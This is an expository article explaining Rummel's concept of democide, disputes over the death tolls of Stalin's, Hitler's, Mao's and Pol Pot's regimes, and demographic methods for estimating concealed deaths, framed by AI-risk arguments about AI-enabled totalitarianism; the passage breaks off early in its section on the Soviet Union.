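# Democide and the death toll of twentieth-century totalitarian regimes

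## What democide means and which deaths it counts

Democide is the killing of unarmed people by a government. The political scientist Rummel proposed the word in *Definition of Democide*, a chapter of his 1994 book *Death by Government*, because he found no existing term that covered all the ways states had killed civilians and prisoners. It includes deaths in gas chambers, by firing squad, from starvation in labour camps and, under certain conditions, from famine. A few totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century account for some of the largest tolls. Historians still disagree about how large those tolls were, partly because the records are poor and partly because they disagree about which deaths to attribute to a government.

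These tolls now figure in debates about artificial intelligence. In the 80,000 Hours article *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare (2024) writes that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than 100 years, and that advanced AI could help future ones to last. War, resistance at home and the death of the dictator have ended such regimes, usually within a few decades. Clare argues that AI could weaken all of these forces. A lead in AI could give a state weapons that no rival can match, surveillance could expose dissidents before they organise, and an AI system could keep pursuing the dictator's goals after his death. Clare puts the chance of entrenchment, the removal of these forces, at well under 1%, but thinks it would be bad enough to deserve attention.

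None of the article's thirteen notes gives a source for the 100 million, and neither does 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, a newsletter post that Clare opens with the same sentence. Elsewhere in the article, he makes a weaker claim about a somewhat different set of events. He lists particular crimes, among them the Holocaust, the Ukrainian famine, the Great Leap Forward, the purges across the Soviet republics and the war crimes of Imperial Japan, and puts their combined toll at "tens of millions, and perhaps over 100 million".

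Clare's figure may come from the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Clare cites on other points, but this is a guess. Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians. He attributes about 20 million deaths to the Soviet Union, 25 million to Nazi Germany and 65 million to Maoist China, or 110 million in all. A page about totalitarianism on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, puts the toll at over 125 million. According to a note on the forum, that number comes from an encyclopedia article Peter Bernholz published in 2000.

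Caplan's total of 110 million deaths includes 30 million that he attributes to starvation in the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to industrialise China and collectivise its farms. Without them the total is 80 million, so his figures support the phrase "over 100 million" only if deaths from famine count as killings.

The death toll matters to people weighing two dangers from AI. One is a mass-casualty attack, in which a state, a group or a single person kills very many people, for instance by releasing a pathogen that AI helped to design. The other is an AI-enabled tyranny, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to hold on to power. Keeping the most capable systems in few hands would make such an attack less likely but such a tyranny more likely. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) acknowledges that the risk of someone misusing bioweapons would be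 much lower if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, but warns that a small group with unchecked power could commit atrocities that would appal most people, and gives the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia as an example. Anyone who counts the deaths from an attack but only the loss of freedom under a tyranny will lean towards concentrating power. If tyrannies kill tens of millions, the comparison has to include those deaths, and that requires a roughly accurate estimate of them.

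The evidence comes from four regimes. Joseph Stalin ruled the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until 1953. Adolf Hitler ruled Germany from 1933 to 1945, and Mao Zedong ruled the People's Republic of China from 1949 to 1976. Pol Pot led the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia, which took the name Democratic Kampuchea, from 1975 to 1979.

### Totalitarian regimes, genocide, politicide and mass killing

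A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that tries to subject the whole life of its population to the state and an official ideology. Clare emphasizes the complete, enforced subservience of the entire populace. Caplan uses a checklist by the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology that claims to cover everything, a single party under a leader that dominates the state, police terror, party control of the armed forces and the means of communication, and central command of the economy. Most autocracies do not meet this standard. China remained a dictatorship after Mao, but Caplan classes it as authoritarian rather than totalitarian because Deng Xiaoping reduced the role of ideology in daily life and let peasants farm for themselves.

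Caplan remarks that the Nazi state tried to control virtually every area of life only towards the end of the Second World War, whereas Lenin set about remaking Russian society as soon as he had power. Starting the German count in 1933 therefore includes some years when the regime was still becoming totalitarian. This makes little difference to the toll, since the Nazis did most of their killing during the war.

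"Genocide" is the best-known word for mass murder by a state, and it is a poor unit for a death toll. Raphael Lemkin coined it in 1944 from the Greek *genos*, a race or tribe, and the Latin root for killing. The United Nations General Assembly recognised genocide as a crime in 1946 and adopted the Genocide Convention two years later. Under the Convention, a person commits genocide by doing any of five things with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such":

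- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically;
- imposing measures to prevent births within it;
- forcibly transferring its children to another group.

Genocide can therefore take place without anyone being killed, as when a state takes a people's children away in order to end that people. Many killings also fall outside the Convention, because it protects only four kinds of group, and social classes and political parties are not among them. When Soviet officials executed landlords for being landlords, or when German troops in Yugoslavia shot civilians at random in reprisal for sabotage, the victims did not die as members of a protected group. Rummel observed that the concept of genocide does not even account for the millions whom the Nazis killed.

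To close the gap, some scholars stretched "genocide" to cover any mass murder by a government, or even colonists' unintended spread of disease, which left the word with no fixed meaning. Others coined new terms. Rummel and the political scientist Barbara Harff independently arrived at *politicide*, a government's premeditated killing of people because of their politics or for political purposes. *Mass killing* is the intentional and indiscriminate killing of a large number of people by agents of the state, as when soldiers throw grenades into prison cells before they retreat. Rummel uses the older terms "mass murder" and "massacre" for this, and reserves "terror" for cases in which the secret police target a particular person.

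Even together, these terms don't cover every killing. Rummel's best example is killing by quota. Soviet, Chinese and North Vietnamese communist authorities ordered local units to kill a set number of "enemies of the people" and left the units to find them. A person killed to fill the quota may not have been political at all. Others wasted away in camps because they had broken a petty rule or because the state needed labour. Rummel mentions women whom the Germans seized on a road in Ukraine and sent to Germany to work. He wanted one word for all these deaths and based its definition on ordinary murder.

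### Rummel's definition, clause by clause

Democide, in its core meaning, is the intentional killing by a government of an unarmed person or people. As with murder, the killer's motive does not matter. Democide includes the killings committed in a genocide, along with politicide, mass killing and terror. It excludes acts that destroy a people without killing anyone, so a programme to prevent births may be genocide but adds nothing to a total of democide.

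Rummel then divides democide into deaths that a government designs and deaths that it causes through recklessness.

Rummel's list of deaths by design begins with the killing of people for what they are, believe or say: their religion, race, language, ethnicity, national origin, class, politics or speech, or actions that the government construes as opposition. Killing such people's relatives, colleagues, teachers or students counts too. He adds killing to fill a quota, killing in the course of forced labour or enslavement, massacre (including the massacre of prisoners of war and captured rebels), the imposition of lethal living conditions, and wartime attacks aimed directly at noncombatants. He also includes what he calls a requisition system, in which officials take all the food that peasants have grown and leave them to starve. He therefore counts some famines as deliberate killing and does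 not need to appeal to recklessness to include them.

The clause on recklessness covers governments that cause death through an "intentionally or knowingly reckless and depraved disregard for life". Under it, Rummel counts deaths from conditions in prisons, concentration camps, labour camps, prisoner-of-war camps and even camps for army recruits. He also counts deaths from medical experiments, torture and beatings, and from murder, rape and looting that the authorities encourage or condone. He includes deaths from forced deportations and expulsions, and from a famine or epidemic when the authorities withhold aid or knowingly make it deadlier.

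"Government" has a broad meaning here. The Communist Party of China counts as a government because it governed in fact, and so does a rebel or warlord army that rules territory it has conquered. Killings by private groups count when the state approves of them, helps with them or tolerates them, as with the death squads of Guatemala and El Salvador. The victims need not be citizens of the state that kills them. This matters for Germany because, as Caplan notes, the Nazis directed most of their atrocities at the people of occupied countries, while the Soviet Union directed most of its atrocities at its own people.

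The definition is hardest to apply in wartime. Soldiers killed in battle are not victims of democide, and neither are civilians who die of battle-related disease or hunger. For other wartime killings, Rummel follows the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, counting those that international agreements prohibit and excluding those they expressly permit. He excludes civilians killed in an attack on a munitions plant, in crossfire, or by a stray bomb that hits a school, unless the attackers recklessly ignored a high risk of hitting the school. He counts civilians killed when an air force targets a whole city and people who starve under an indiscriminate food blockade.

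Rummel applies this rule to democracies as well. He counts the British and American fire-bombing of Hamburg in 1943, the bombing of Tokyo, the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the largely British blockade of Germany and its allies during and after the First World War. When a colleague wrote to him in distress at seeing such raids counted as American democide, he quoted Protocol I, which obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants. States agreed on that protocol only in 1977, so Rummel judges the 1940s by a later standard. He says it makes no difference to him whether a government had signed.

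Because the term is this broad, a total labelled "democide" can include deaths that totalitarian regimes did not cause. Rummel's final figure of 262 million covers all governments in the twentieth century and includes 50 million deaths he attributes to colonial rule. Critics such as Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, reject the methods behind this figure.

The definition also has three express exclusions:

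- executions for crimes that most countries regard as capital, such as murder, rape, spying and treason, provided that there is no evidence that the government invented the charge;
- the killing of civilians who have weapons in their hands during a riot or mob action;
- the deaths of noncombatants in an attack whose primary target is military.

Each exclusion has a limit. Executions that followed the Soviet show trials of the late 1930s count as democide, even though a court ordered them. So do executions for acts that other countries treat as trivial or non-capital. Rummel's examples are a peasant who picks up grain at the edge of a collective's field, a worker who tells a joke about the government, and an engineer who makes a miscalculation.

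### Practical intentionality, and where it strains

Much of the dispute over these regimes concerns people whom nobody had decided to kill. Rummel's example is the transport of Soviet political prisoners to the labour camps, during which hundreds of thousands died from heat, cold, hunger and thirst or were killed by guards and criminals. The regime did not want these deaths, since it lost a labourer with each one. Rummel still counts them. He writes that when a government causes death through reckless and depraved indifference to human life, "the deaths were as though intended", and he calls this practical intentionality.

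The natural objection is that democide merges murder with negligence or failed policy. Criminal law keeps these apart. A planner who forces farmers into communes because he wrongly believes the harvest will double has done something different from an official who has villagers machine-gunned, even if more people die from the planner's policy. A single total hides this difference, and most people who read "killed" in a sentence such as Clare's will think of the villagers.

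Rummel answers that the law already treats some deaths as murder even when the killer did not wish to kill. If someone imprisons a girl in a house, forces her to do exhausting work all day, barely feeds or clothes her and watches her weaken until she dies, her death is murder even if the captor would have preferred to keep his servant. This reply is strong for camps, prisons and deportation trains, where the captor controls the food, the victim cannot leave, and anybody in charge can see what is happening and could easily stop it.

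Rummel's other example is weaker. He says that a mother who lets her baby die of malnutrition through neglect has committed murder. Many courts would call that manslaughter, unless she understood that the baby was dying and let it happen. His formal definition is stricter than this example because it requires *knowing* recklessness. An official who does not know that people are starving, and who sends grain once he finds out, has not committed democide, even if a foolish policy caused the famine. Rummel extends the rule to omissions, but his wording still implies knowledge. He says that deaths may be democide if high officials "purposely" allowed lethal conditions to continue and issued no public warning, as in Ethiopia in the 1970s.

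So the objection is only partly right. Rummel separates recklessness from honest error, but his total combines deaths from recklessness with deliberate murders. Anyone who thinks the moral difference between those two is large will need the separate figures. Recklessness is not enough for the narrower concept of genocide, because the Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy the group. Harff, who reviewed *Death by Government* critically in 1996, returned to the comparison between democide and genocide twenty years later.

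The definition also creates a practical problem, because a historian must establish what the rulers knew, and when, before deciding whether a famine belongs in the total. Rummel thought this would seldom cause trouble. He wrote that democide is unambiguous in the vast majority of episodes, and that it is the number of dead that remains hazy. That may be true of most episodes, but a single doubtful one can account for an enormous number of deaths.

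### Rummel's reversal on Mao's famine

The Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 was such an episode, and Rummel changed his mind about it. He explains both his earlier view and his new one in *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China* (Rummel, 2005), two emails sent to a long list of correspondents.

Rummel had never doubted that Mao's policies caused the famine. In his earlier reconstruction, Mao wanted to catch up with the West in iron and steel, and he forced nearly all peasants to give up their land, livestock, tools and homes and live in regimented communes. Local managers, afraid of the consequences of missing their quotas, reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The leaders in Beijing believed the reports and thought they had surplus grain to export. Then travelling officials noticed signs of hunger, an investigating team confirmed mass starvation, and the Party stopped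 exporting food and began to import it. On this account, Mao was ignorant at first and acted when he learned the truth, so Rummel's definition of democide excluded the deaths. He estimated that 27 million people had died and counted none of them as democide.

In 2005 Rummel read Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography *Mao: The Unknown Story* and concluded that Mao had known about the famine from the beginning, had not cared, and had tried to take still more food from the peasants to pay for his ambitions abroad, until a meeting of 7,000 senior Party members overruled him. In a message that the blog Marginal Revolution (2005) reprinted, Rummel said of the scholars who had always counted the famine, "They were right and I was wrong."

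Because of what he came to believe about Mao's state of mind, Rummel raised the number of famine deaths he counted as democide from zero to 38 million. This roughly doubled his total for Communist China, from 38,702,000 to 76,702,000. *20th Century Democide*, the index page of his website, records both changes.

Most of the increase, about 27 million deaths, came from reclassifying famine deaths that Rummel had already acknowledged. The other 11 million came from a higher estimate of how many people died. Rummel had earlier estimated 27 million famine deaths, but he accepted Chang and Halliday's figure of 38 million because he trusted their sources. If he had reclassified his own figure and changed nothing else, the total would have been 65.7 million.

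| Rummel's total for Communist China, 1928–1987 | Famine deaths included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2005 | none | 38.7 million |
| With his own earlier famine estimate (calculated here) | 27 million | 65.7 million |
| After 2005 | 38 million | 76.7 million |

Rummel's total of 76.7 million covers 1928 to 1987. It includes about 3.4 million deaths that he attributes to the Communists before they took power in 1949, and nearly 900,000 from 1976 to 1987, almost all of them after Mao's death. His figures for 1949 to 1975 come to about 34.4 million without the famine and 72.4 million with it. Some people quote 77 million as the number that Mao killed while ruling China, but that figure includes deaths from before and after his rule.

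Rummel concluded that "the famine was intentional", but his evidence, even if accepted in full, supports a weaker claim. A ruler who knows that people are starving and takes more grain for another purpose shows reckless disregard, which meets the second part of the definition. He has not necessarily set out to starve them. The distinction does not change Rummel's total, because both parts count in full, but it matters to anyone who reads "76.7 million murdered" and wants to know how many of those people the state meant to kill. The case for the change also rests largely on one biography. A historian who doubts its account of what Mao knew has a reason to return to the old entry of zero, even while agreeing with Rummel about how many people died.

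### Three counts

Sorting deaths by how people died and giving a separate figure at each stage avoids this difficulty, since the manner of death is usually easier to establish than a ruler's intent. Three counts do this for all four regimes.

| Count | Deaths it includes |
|---|---|
| Direct killing | Execution, massacre, gassing and torture, and deliberate attacks on civilians such as the bombing of a city |
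| Direct killing plus camps and deportations | The above, and deaths from hunger, disease, exposure and overwork among prisoners, forced labourers, prisoners of war and deportees |
| Direct killing plus camps, deportations and famine | All of the above, and deaths from hunger and related disease in the wider population where government policy caused the famine or made it worse |

A reader who accepts Rummel's reply about the captive girl but considers a particular famine a blunder can stop counting at camps and deportations, while one who thinks the rulers knew can continue to the last row. That row includes deaths from policy regardless of what the leaders understood at the time, so placing a famine there does not settle whether it was democide.

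The manner of death determines the category. A camp inmate whom the guards shoot counts under direct killing, while one who dies of typhus counts under camps. A peasant who starves in his own village after officials have taken the grain counts under famine, even though Rummel might call the requisition deliberate murder. These categories are hardest to apply to Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge forced peasants to work in collectivised fields under penalty of death, took virtually the whole harvest and refused them adequate medical care. An ordinary village therefore had much in common with a labour camp. Deaths from hunger and disease in those villages count under famine, but the distinction between camp and famine is less meaningful there than in the Soviet Union or China.

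## How to estimate deaths that a state concealed

Each of the three counts requires numbers that the government hid or never collected. Investigators can use four kinds of evidence: the perpetrators' own records, population counts from before and after the killing, surveys that ask survivors about their relatives, and graves. They try the records first, since these can give a name, a date and the office responsible. If the records are missing or incomplete, they turn to population counts, and if those are poor, they have to collect new evidence themselves.

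### The state's own records

Prison logs, execution orders and death certificates cover the deaths that officials noticed and had some reason to write down. The files of the Soviet secret police are the best-known example, but the smaller case of Chad shows the method more clearly. Hissène Habré ruled the country from 1982 to 1990, and his political police ran their own prisons. In 2001, Human Rights Watch found thousands of their documents by chance in an abandoned headquarters (Human Rights Watch 2010).

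*State Coordinated Violence in Chad under Hissène Habré* (Silva, Klingner and Weikart, 2010) analyses these papers for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which applies statistics to human rights cases. It uses the daily logs and death certificates to calculate a death rate, which was 30 to 87 per 1,000 prisoners according to *Chad*, HRDAG's question-and-answer page about the study. A later HRDAG report (2015) finds that in the worst period, from September 1985 to January 1987, prisoners died at hundreds of times the rate of adult men in Chad. The files also show that Habré knew about the deaths, which a census could not show. This matters because Rummel's definition of democide depends on what the rulers knew.

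A total from such records is a minimum, because nobody logs the villager whom soldiers shoot in a field, and officials can burn files before they leave. The Chadian papers document hundreds of deaths in prison, whereas a truth commission in 1992 accused the regime of 40,000 political killings, according to Human Rights Watch. The commission's figure covers killings everywhere, and Habré's successor had set up the commission, so the gap between the two figures does not measure what the files missed. Prison files also cannot show whether the 40,000 figure is right.

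Records give a minimum except where officers had quotas of enemies to kill, because an officer with a quota has a reason to report more deaths than he caused. The total is then a safe minimum only if the entries identify individuals and somebody has removed the duplicates.

When death registration fails, the records often contain warning signs, such as a series that stops or a sudden rise in deaths of unknown cause. *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* describes how Dutch death registration deteriorated from the second half of 1944, as the fighting reached the country. Registrars missed more deaths and recorded many more with an unknown cause. No national bulletins appeared for July 1944 to December 1945, so the researchers used local sources to fill the gap. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) distinguishes between events missing from every source and known events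 with an uncertain number of dead. Close study of the surviving files helps only with the known events.

### Population balance and excess deaths

An investigator without usable records can compare two censuses. Everyone alive at the first count, and everyone who has since entered the population by birth or migration, should appear in the second count unless they have died or left. Hence:

deaths = first population + births + net migration − second population

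Net migration is arrivals minus departures. The result includes every death in the period, including people who died of old age. To isolate the effect of the crisis, demographers subtract the deaths they would have expected in normal conditions:

excess deaths = deaths − baseline mortality × person-years

A person-year is one person living for one year, so 100 million people over three years make 300 million person-years. Baseline mortality is the normal death rate.

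The first formula wrongly counts anyone whom the second census missed as dead. *Characteristics, availability and uses of vital registration and other mortality data sources* reports that South African censuses missed an estimated 10.7% of the population in 1996 and 17.6% in 2001. If two censuses missed the same shares of a country of 100 million where nobody died, moved or had a child, the formula would still give 6.9 million deaths.

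A crisis can make the population count taken after it unreliable. Early Western historians of China believed that the eighth-century An Lushan rebellion had killed about 70% of the population, because the recorded population fell by that much. Gaddy and Gargiulo (2025), in *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, explain that the war had mainly destroyed the tax authorities' ability to count people.

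Errors in the first count distort the estimate just as much. Verpoorten (2014), in *Rwanda*, criticises Davenport and Stam's claim that the 1994 genocide killed 200,000 Tutsi. The two researchers subtracted 300,000 survivors from an assumed 506,000 Tutsi in 1993, a figure they had extrapolated from a 1952 census using a growth rate of 2.5% a year and a deduction for refugees. If another 300,000 Tutsi had lived in Rwanda, the same subtraction would have given about 500,000 deaths.

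Often nobody counted the births either. Researchers then project the population counted before the crisis forward at its earlier growth rate, project the population counted afterward backward, and take the gap between the two at the time of the crisis as the death toll. Gaddy and Gargiulo tested this shortcut on the 1918 influenza pandemic in British India, using the censuses of 1911 and 1921. Their starting assumptions gave 20.7 million deaths. They then varied the inputs within limits they considered plausible.

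| What Gaddy and Gargiulo varied | Deaths in British India (millions) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting assumptions) | 20.7 |
| Completeness of the two censuses | 14.8 to 30.5 |
| Growth rates before and after the pandemic, by a quarter either way | 14.6 to 26.9 |
| Effects of the pandemic on births and migration | 11.7 to 22.7 |
| All of these together | −0.8 to 39.4 |

A negative death toll is obviously wrong, but a believable one can be just as wrong without anyone noticing. Gaddy and Gargiulo also compared published estimates from this family of methods, including simple subtractions, with results from better methods for eight crises. The only estimate for the Irish potato famine was fairly close, at 860,000 deaths against 1 million, but estimates for the other crises were commonly too high or too low by a factor of two or three. They conclude that anyone with data good enough for the shortcut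 could use a better method, and that without such data the result is uninformative.

If a country has sound censuses, it is better to do the accounting separately for each sex and age group. Death rates vary greatly with age, so this makes the estimate of expected deaths more accurate, and the ages of the missing help show why they are missing (Heuveline 2015, *The boundaries of genocide*). A shortage of men aged 30, for example, cannot come from a recent fall in births. Surveys of women's past pregnancies can also supply births that no registrar recorded, as China's 1982 fertility survey did for the years of Mao's famine.

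### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has 100 million people at its first census and 100 million again three years later, after a famine and a wave of arrests. Nobody enters or leaves. Women normally have 12 million babies in three years, but during the crisis they have 9 million. The first formula gives 100 + 9 + 0 − 100 = 9 million deaths.

Suppose that 9 million people died over 300 million person-years. If the normal death rate is 15 per 1,000 a year, 4.5 million of them would have died anyway, which leaves 4.5 million excess deaths. A researcher who assumes a normal rate of 10 per 1,000 gets 6 million excess deaths, and one who assumes 20 gets 3 million. The highest estimate is twice the lowest, even though all three use the same total number of deaths.

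A hypothetical death register for the same population recorded 7.2 million deaths in the three years and a rate of 12 per 1,000 before the crisis. Without correction, these figures give 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.6 million excess deaths. If the register missed a fifth of all deaths throughout, the true figures are 9 million deaths and 15 per 1,000, and the excess is again 4.5 million. A researcher who takes the 9 million from the censuses but the uncorrected 12 per 1,000 from the register gets 5.4 million. Under-registration can therefore make the estimate too low or too high, depending on which figures are left uncorrected.

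Registration usually becomes less complete in a crisis. If the clerks recorded only 60% of deaths during it, the 7.2 million entries represent 12 million deaths, and the excess is 7.5 million. But the censuses imply 9 million deaths, so the two estimates would differ by 3 million, and at least one of them would have to be wrong.

The last difficulty is the birth deficit, the 3 million babies whom women would normally have had but did not. A researcher who does not know that births fell will enter 12 million births in the first formula instead of 9 million. The result is 12 million deaths, 7.5 million of them excess, but 3 million of those excess deaths are of people who were never born. A demographer may report the birth deficit beside the deaths, since it is a real loss of population, but should not count it as deaths.

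| Assumptions (invented figures, in millions) | Deaths | Expected deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual births, baseline 20 per 1,000 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Register at face value | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Actual births, baseline 15 per 1,000 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Actual births, uncorrected baseline of 12 per 1,000 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Actual births, baseline 10 per 1,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
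| Normal births, baseline 15 per 1,000 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Normal births, baseline 10 per 1,000 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

The same two censuses therefore support estimates from 3 million to 9 million, even if both censuses are accurate. If the second one missed 2 million people, every estimate that relies on it is about 2 million too high.

Disagreements about the baseline are hard to settle because the baseline describes something that did not happen. *Inferring the impact of humanitarian responses on population mortality* lists the usual obstacles. The last good census may be decades old, the country may already have been in crisis before the new one began, and death rates may differ widely between regions. If mortality had been falling for years, a researcher must also decide whether the decline would have continued.

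Even when every death is registered, an estimate of excess deaths depends on which years are chosen as the baseline. *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021* calculated excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic for 33 countries, using each of the 66 possible runs of consecutive years from 2009 to 2019 as the baseline. Averaging over all 66 gave results 4.6 percentage points lower than using 2017 to 2019 alone. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (2020) argues that a hurricane is an easy case, because it is fairly clear what life would have been like without it, and that estimates for wars are unlikely to be better.

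### Asking survivors

When death registers are missing, researchers can survey people about their own families. *The Network Survival Method for Estimating Adult Mortality* describes the most common form, in which respondents list their brothers and sisters, with each one's date of birth and, if they have died, date of death. Each interview covers several people, some of them dead, and researchers scale the results up to the whole population. If the survey also asks how each person died, researchers can separate killings from deaths by hunger and illness, which they cannot do with two censuses alone.

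The main fault of surveys that ask people about their siblings is that a death is recorded only if a sibling survives to report it. Suppose that in one family of four siblings everyone lives, and in another three die. Interviewers who speak to every survivor will hear about the first family four times and the second once. If respondents count themselves, the pooled answers give 3 deaths among 20 reported siblings, or 15%, when the true rate is 3 in 8, or 37.5%.

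*Improving the Measurement of Maternal Mortality* describes Gakidou and King's correction, which weights each answer by one divided by the number of surviving siblings. In the example, this restores the true figure of 3 in 8. The correction cannot account for a family in which all four siblings died, because none is left to answer, so Gakidou and King have to extrapolate from a model for such families. A regime that hunts down its enemies' relatives makes this bias worse by concentrating deaths in particular families.

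Surveys can also miss deaths that respondents are afraid to report or have forgotten. *High levels of mortality, exposure to violence and psychological distress*, a study of a camp in northeast Syria, notes that airstrikes had killed entire families at once and that some respondents may have kept quiet about relatives who died fighting. *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* tested memory over three decades by comparing the sibling deaths that Iraqis reported in 2011 with press accounts of when the violence had been worst.

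Asking about deaths in two ways can also expose errors. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* reanalyses a survey of 1,976 Iraqi households that covered 2003 to mid-2011. The violent deaths that people reported in their households imply a toll of about 200,000. Counting only those with a death certificate gives 140,000, as do people's answers about their siblings. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so chance may explain part of the difference, but quoting only the first figure would hide the gap between the estimates.

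### Counting graves

Graves provide evidence that does not depend on witnesses or official records. Heuveline describes investigations of mass graves that begin with satellite images and ground-penetrating radar, then use interviews and sometimes forensic work to establish when and how the people died. This evidence concerns violent deaths, and it misses bodies that the killers burned, scattered or threw into rivers. When a count multiplies the number of pits by an assumed number of bodies in each, its accuracy depends on that assumption.

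Silva and Ball (2006), in *The Profile of Human Rights Violations in Timor-Leste, 1974-1999*, studied the Indonesian occupation using ordinary cemeteries, which record deaths from any cause. Earlier estimates of the occupation's toll ranged from 40,000 to more than 200,000. All relied on either calculations from census figures or the intuition of informed observers, which the historian Robert Cribb considered the two weakest methods. Timor-Leste's truth commission therefore took testimony from 7,668 people, surveyed 1,396 randomly chosen households and visited every public cemetery, where its staff recorded about 319,000 separate graves.

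Only about half of the graves had a full name and dates. Families had buried some of their dead privately or in remote places, and many markers had decayed or disappeared. People also put up fewer markers when mortality is highest, so a cemetery census is least complete for the years an investigator most wants to know about. A fall in marked graves during a known famine is a sign of this undercount.

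Silva and Ball dealt with such gaps by comparing their sources. The technique, multiple systems estimation, uses the overlap between lists of victims to estimate how many appear on none. In its simplest form:

total victims = names on the first list × names on the second list ÷ names on both

Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 names appear on both. The first list contains 300 of the 500 names on the second, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all victims, there were 1,000 victims, and 200 of them appear on neither list. The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails for prominent victims, because everyone records them, and the estimate is then too low.

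Silva and Ball used this method to estimate 18,600 killings in Timor-Leste, give or take 1,000. They used the household survey to estimate 84,200 deaths from hunger and illness beyond the number expected in peacetime, give or take 11,000. They present the sum, 102,800, as a minimum because many people who could have remembered the dead had died or left. Gaddy and Gargiulo found that death toll estimates based on total population figures ranged from under 95,000 to 345,000 for 1975 to 1979 alone.

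### What an excess-death figure leaves open

Silva and Ball separated killings from deaths due to hunger and illness because whoever shoots a civilian is plainly responsible for the death, while responsibility for hunger is more complicated. An excess-death figure does not show that difference, because it is one total minus another, and neither total includes names, causes of death or orders. A prisoner shot by guards and a child who died of measles in a district without doctors each add one death to the figure.

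People can agree on the number of excess deaths and still disagree about who was responsible for them. In 1971, about 9.9 million people fled from the Pakistani army in what is now Bangladesh to camps in India, where food and medicine ran short. *Death toll among the Bangladeshi refugees of the 1971 war* (Adhikari, Islam and Jalal, 2025) estimates the refugees' excess deaths by subtracting expected natural deaths from actual deaths. Someone who blames the army for driving these people out will attribute the excess deaths to Pakistan, while someone else may attribute a share to the conditions in the camps.

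Choosing which dates to cover raises a similar problem. Heuveline thinks a regime that takes over after a civil war, or falls during a famine it helped to cause, is probably responsible for some of the deaths just before or after its rule. But he sees no prospect of agreement on how many, so he counts only deaths during its rule.

Excess deaths can leave out people whom the state killed directly. If police shoot a sick man who would have died a year later, he adds nothing to the excess over a three-year period that includes both dates, because he was already among the expected deaths.

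Demographers can partly infer how people died from their ages. Hunger and disease kill many infants and old people, so a large excess of deaths among young men suggests violence. Heuveline separates violent deaths from others by comparing the ages of the dead with tables for populations with high natural mortality, though he warns that the split depends on how well those tables fit. Ages do not show whether anyone intended the deaths. In Timor-Leste, killings rose and fell from year to year with deaths from hunger and illness (a correlation of 0.81). Silva and Ball infer that the two probably had a common cause, but that does not establish that anyone planned the hunger. Evidence of intent has to come from orders, reports and what officials did when they learned that people were dying.

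### Reporting a range

Because the inputs are uncertain, the estimate should be a range, which can be calculated in two ways. One is to combine all the low assumptions to get a lower bound and all the high ones to get an upper bound. In the invented example, these scenario bounds are 3 million and 9 million deaths. They show the range that the evidence allows, but not which part of it is more likely.

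To produce a probability distribution, the researcher must also decide how likely each value of each input is. The researcher then draws a value for every input at random, calculates the toll, and repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times, as Heuveline did for Cambodia. For the invented country, suppose that every number of births from 9 to 12 million is equally likely, that every baseline from 10 to 20 per 1,000 is equally likely, and that the two are independent. Half of the results then lie between 5.1 and 6.9 million, and 95% lie between 3.7 and 8.3 million. Extreme tolls are rare because they occur only when both inputs are extreme.

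The percentages are less objective than they look, because someone chose the likelihoods behind them. Heuveline admits that some subjectivity is unavoidable. If all the choices share a mistake, such as trust in a bad census, the true number can fall outside the interval. But critics can see each choice, change it and rerun the calculation. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* applies this approach to the Gaza war of 2023–2024, with an explicit distribution for how far the reported toll is too high or too low.

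Many published ranges give only the lowest and highest of several historians' best guesses. They leave out the margin of error of each guess, and they will be narrow if the historians all used the same faulty census. Medical Xpress (2015) quotes Heuveline's complaint that people who find a few estimates between two round numbers "report the range without reflecting the uncertainty attached to it".

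### Checklist for a published toll

- What does the number count: documented killings, all deaths, excess deaths, or a loss of population that includes missing births?
- Which years and which territory does it cover, and does it include deaths just before or after the regime?
- Which baseline death rate did the researcher use, and what happens to the toll if the rate is 5 per 1,000 higher or lower?
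- How complete were the censuses or registers, and did the crisis damage the later ones?
- Did births fall, and where did the researcher get the number of births?
- Whom could the evidence not include, such as families without survivors, people whom no official recorded, or bodies without graves?
- Does a second source that does not rely on the first give a similar figure?
- Is the range a set of scenarios, a probability interval or a collection of other people's estimates?
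- Are there separate figures for direct killing, for camps and deportations, and for famine?

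## The Soviet Union under Stalin

Between 1929 and 1953, Stalin's government shot about a million people. Roughly three million more died in its prisons, camps and places of exile, and famines killed another 6.5 to 10 million. These estimates come largely from police files and censuses that the Soviet state kept secret until the late 1980s. Historians who wrote before then lacked these records, and some of their totals were several times too high.

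### Estimates made without the archives

The most influential early estimate came from the British historian Robert Conquest, in *The Great Terror* (1968). Conquest relied on memoirs, defectors' reports and the recollections of former prisoners. He assumed that the camps held an average of 8 million people from 1936 to 1950 and that 10% of them died each year, which gives 12 million deaths. Adding executions, earlier camp deaths and the victims of collectivisation, the forced merger of peasant farms into collective ones, he reached a total of 20 million, and he suspected that the real figure might be 50% higher. In a later edition he lowered the total to at least 15 million.

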